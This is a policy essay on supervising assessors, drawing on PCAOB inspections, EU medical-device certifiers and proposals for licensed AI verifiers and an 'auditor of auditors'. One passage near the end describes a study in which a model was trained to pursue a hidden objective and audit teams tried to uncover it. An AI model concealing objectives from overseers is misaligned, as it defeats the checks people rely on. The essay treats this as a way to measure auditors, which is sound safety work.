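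### Who checks the PCAOB

The combined deficiency rate at the four largest audit firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. If the previous trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that the inspectors, or those above them, may have become more lenient. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the smaller improvement a year earlier, but published none this time. In between, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

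The dates on the reports are another clue. The PCAOB dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the drafts. The author admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. He calculates that chance alone would produce such a large drop in the combined rate once in 14,000 times, but this doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

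Results from earlier years make both explanations plausible. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the rate for the same four firms at 12% in 2020, so 8% is not far below an earlier result. But the rate rose to 26% by 2022, and it seems unlikely that four large firms became twice as careless within two years, so some of the change probably came from the inspectors.

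The PCAOB's completed enforcement actions also fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its fines for poor audits halved to $17.6 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that more than 98% of that money came from cases completed before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Her permanent successor, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY partner. The 2026 budget cut enforcement funding by 15%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit enforcement actions fall sharply in 2025* (2026).

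The PCAOB's fines fell even faster than its number of cases, so it didn't simply drop the trivial ones. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a critic inside the organisation complained that about 27% of its enforcement orders between 2022 and early 2025 had punished "traffic violations", such as late reporting, and had produced only 6% of the fines. Dropping only those cases need not have weakened discipline, but it would have reduced fines more slowly than cases.

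An outsider who sees only the published rate can't tell whether it reflects better auditors or more lenient inspectors. The blog post suggests that companies ask their auditors for the draft findings, which the auditors may lawfully share, and that Congress demand the rest. Any supervisor of AI assessors would need something similar, such as a duty to give a legislative committee both its draft and final inspection reports.

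### Medical certifiers after the PIP scandal

European governments reacted to the PIP scandal by supervising notified bodies more closely. Each country had approved and monitored its own notified bodies, and a manufacturer could choose the most lenient one in Europe. In 2012, undercover reporters for the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph found a notified body prepared to approve a fictitious hip implant with a dangerous design.

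From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation then required every notified body to reapply for designation under stricter rules. National authorities must inspect their notified bodies every year and review a sample of the product files those bodies have approved. Reviewing files is much closer to re-checking the bodies' decisions than watching an auditor at work is. For some high-risk implants, an independent expert panel also examines the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence before the body issues a certificate.

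About 80 bodies could certify medical devices before the reforms, and fewer than 60 remained by the late 2010s. Only 18 were designated under the new regulation at the end of 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association. The number rose to 42 by 2023. By February 2026 it was 52, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for.

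The shortage of bodies contributed to long delays. By February 2021 manufacturers had filed 1,840 applications and received 224 certificates. Five years later, 62% of the bodies that had certified quality systems said a new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Certificates that also covered a product took longer, with 31% of bodies reporting 19 to 24 months. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, partly because it feared hospitals would run out of devices.

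Manufacturers are responsible for some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, and IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that files spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer. The reform has also led more than half of medical device companies in the EU to reduce their range of products, according to a study cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). Some of the dropped products may have been unsafe, and others may not have earned enough to justify the paperwork.

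The number of refusals doesn't show how strict the bodies have become. By February 2026 they had refused 989 of nearly 32,000 applications, or about 3%. The most common reasons were that the body wasn't authorised to assess that type of device (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%), so many refusals were unrelated to safety. A strict body may also make a manufacturer correct a fault and then approve the device. The survey counts applications, certificates and months, so it can't show whether patients are safer.

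The reform has also left much of the market with a few bodies. Two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. A government that wanted to close one of the two would have to find other bodies to handle more than 1,000 certificates, and issuing a new certificate can take more than a year. Supervisors of AI assessors could face the same problem if only three or four organisations can test frontier models.

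The EU now wants faster decisions from notified bodies. *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, by the consultancy I3CGLOBAL, lists new maximum times for the stages of a notified body's work on a first certificate, which total 260 days if the stages run one after another. Deadlines prevent a body from leaving a file untouched for months, but they also give examiners a reason to stop asking questions when time is short.

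### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious role for private assessors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods. The government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

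Fathom, an AI governance non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, has promoted a voluntary scheme that resembles California's original SB 813. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would certify developers, who would then receive protection from some lawsuits. Freedman argues that this arrangement separates technical findings from political decisions.

Both versions try to solve the problem that legislators can prohibit an AI system from helping anyone make a biological weapon but can't update the tests every month. Private specialists could, and they would have a reason to develop better tests. The state would also need to supervise only a few verifiers instead of every developer.

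Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks competition would discourage verifiers from being strict. A developer wants a quick, cheap approval, so a verifier that does more than the government's minimum will lose customers. The government licensed credit rating agencies too, but the penalties for their mortgage ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten them. The accountants who audited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. Scholl also argues that customers might not demand strictness, because people other than the buyer would suffer much of the harm from an AI disaster.

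A penalty deters less when it is delayed. Suppose a lenient approval earns a verifier $1 million but carries a 10% chance of a $20 million penalty. If the penalty comes at once, its expected cost is $2 million and leniency doesn't pay. If it comes after ten years and the verifier discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected cost today is about $770,000, which is less than the verifier earned. The managers who approved the model may also have left by then.

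Rare disasters make the problem worse. If a verifier wrongly approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will cause none in the first ten years. A government that judged verifiers by outcomes would then see a perfect record. Hadfield and Clark's scheme, like concern for reputation, would therefore work much better for frequent failures than for rare ones.

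Random assignment is one possible remedy, but Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. It wouldn't necessarily do so, since Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors could still earn more by being accurate. A government could similarly give more assignments to verifiers that performed well in re-checks, so they would compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers.

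Regulators could also penalise verifiers without waiting for an accident. They could punish a verifier for missing a fault that a second examination finds, as the PCAOB does with poor audits, or hold back part of each fee for several years and release it only if no serious error came to light. Both methods require someone who can recognise an error, which a licensing office without its own technical staff couldn't do.

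Scholl's doubts about separating facts from politics apply to these remedies too. A government that dislikes strict verifiers can appoint lenient re-checkers, and the dispute over the PCAOB's results shows how hard this would be to detect. But governments can interfere with any supervisor, including a public agency that does all the testing itself. Publishing the re-checkers' methods and results would at least make interference harder to hide.

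### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a non-profit, but the government would have final approval of its standards. It could withdraw an assessor's accreditation and would be free to change its methods as quickly as private companies do. In the meantime, they want developers, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public studies of how good existing audits are. They also propose that AI evaluators set up their own accreditation programme, with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities.

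Government approval of standards would make this body a stronger check than either ordinary accreditation or the kind that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed for SAFA. Most evaluators are small, and a single programme with specialities would help customers see that an organisation competent to test for deception may know little about biology. But evaluators who accredit each other before a public body exists may be as lenient as the accounting firms that reviewed each other before 2002. The proposal would be safer if people outside the evaluators' circle ran the public studies first.

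An auditor of auditors for frontier AI would have far fewer cases to inspect than the PCAOB. If it re-checked a fifth of all approvals and each re-check found a missed fault 80% of the time, an assessor that wrongly passed ten systems would have about an 83% chance of being caught at least once, but one that wrongly passed two would have only a 29% chance. Since there are only a few frontier developers, the auditor of auditors should re-check every important approval. This would still cost little compared with training the models.

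The second assessor should work without knowing the first one's conclusion, because people can easily find support for an answer that a respected colleague has already given. It should also examine the same version of the model, preferably before release, so that the first assessor can't blame any disagreement on an update. This would require developers to keep an exact copy of the model, its instructions and its tools.

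Supervisors can also test assessors by planting faults for them to find. Laboratories already take similar tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for AI. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

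Such exercises directly measure how often assessors pass a failing system, the figure outsiders most need and almost never have. Four teams are far too few to estimate a rate, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. But a supervisor could repeat the exercise every year with different faults and publish each assessor's score. Some of the test models should be harmless, because otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by failing every model.

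### Assessor liability

Injured people, as well as supervisors, can punish a bad assessment, because they can sue. Assessors try to limit this liability. A fire-safety certificate for a Turkish hotel, Intertek's *FireCheck certificate Liberty Fabay*, describes a system that "significantly reduces the risk of loss or injury from fire". It also excludes Intertek's liability to everyone except the client, including the hotel's guests, although a court might not enforce such a clause against them.

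Courts have usually been cautious about making assessors liable to strangers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover losses from an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, though it allowed a claim for fraud. The court worried that a careless accountant could otherwise owe unlimited sums to an unlimited number of people. The French rulings against TÜV Rheinland went further and compensated patients who had never dealt with the certifier. But some of those patients received their final awards nearly 16 years after inspectors discovered the fraud, so penalties from lawsuits also come late, as Scholl finds they do in licensing.

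Liability would also do little to deter a small assessor. A non-profit with $20 million can't pay for a disaster that costs $10 billion, and the possibility of bankruptcy may drive away careful evaluators before careless ones. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses. An insurer would want to see an assessor's methods before setting a premium and would charge more after a bad re-check, so the assessor would pay part of the penalty before any disaster happened.

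Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices. They don't want to leave victims with nobody to sue. A sensible rule would protect an assessor that did the agreed tests properly and missed a fault nobody knew how to find, but not one that skipped a test or ignored a warning. TÜV would probably have lost under this rule too, because its auditors missed the warning in PIP's purchasing records. But courts will struggle to apply the rule to frontier AI until assessors agree on what a competent examination includes.
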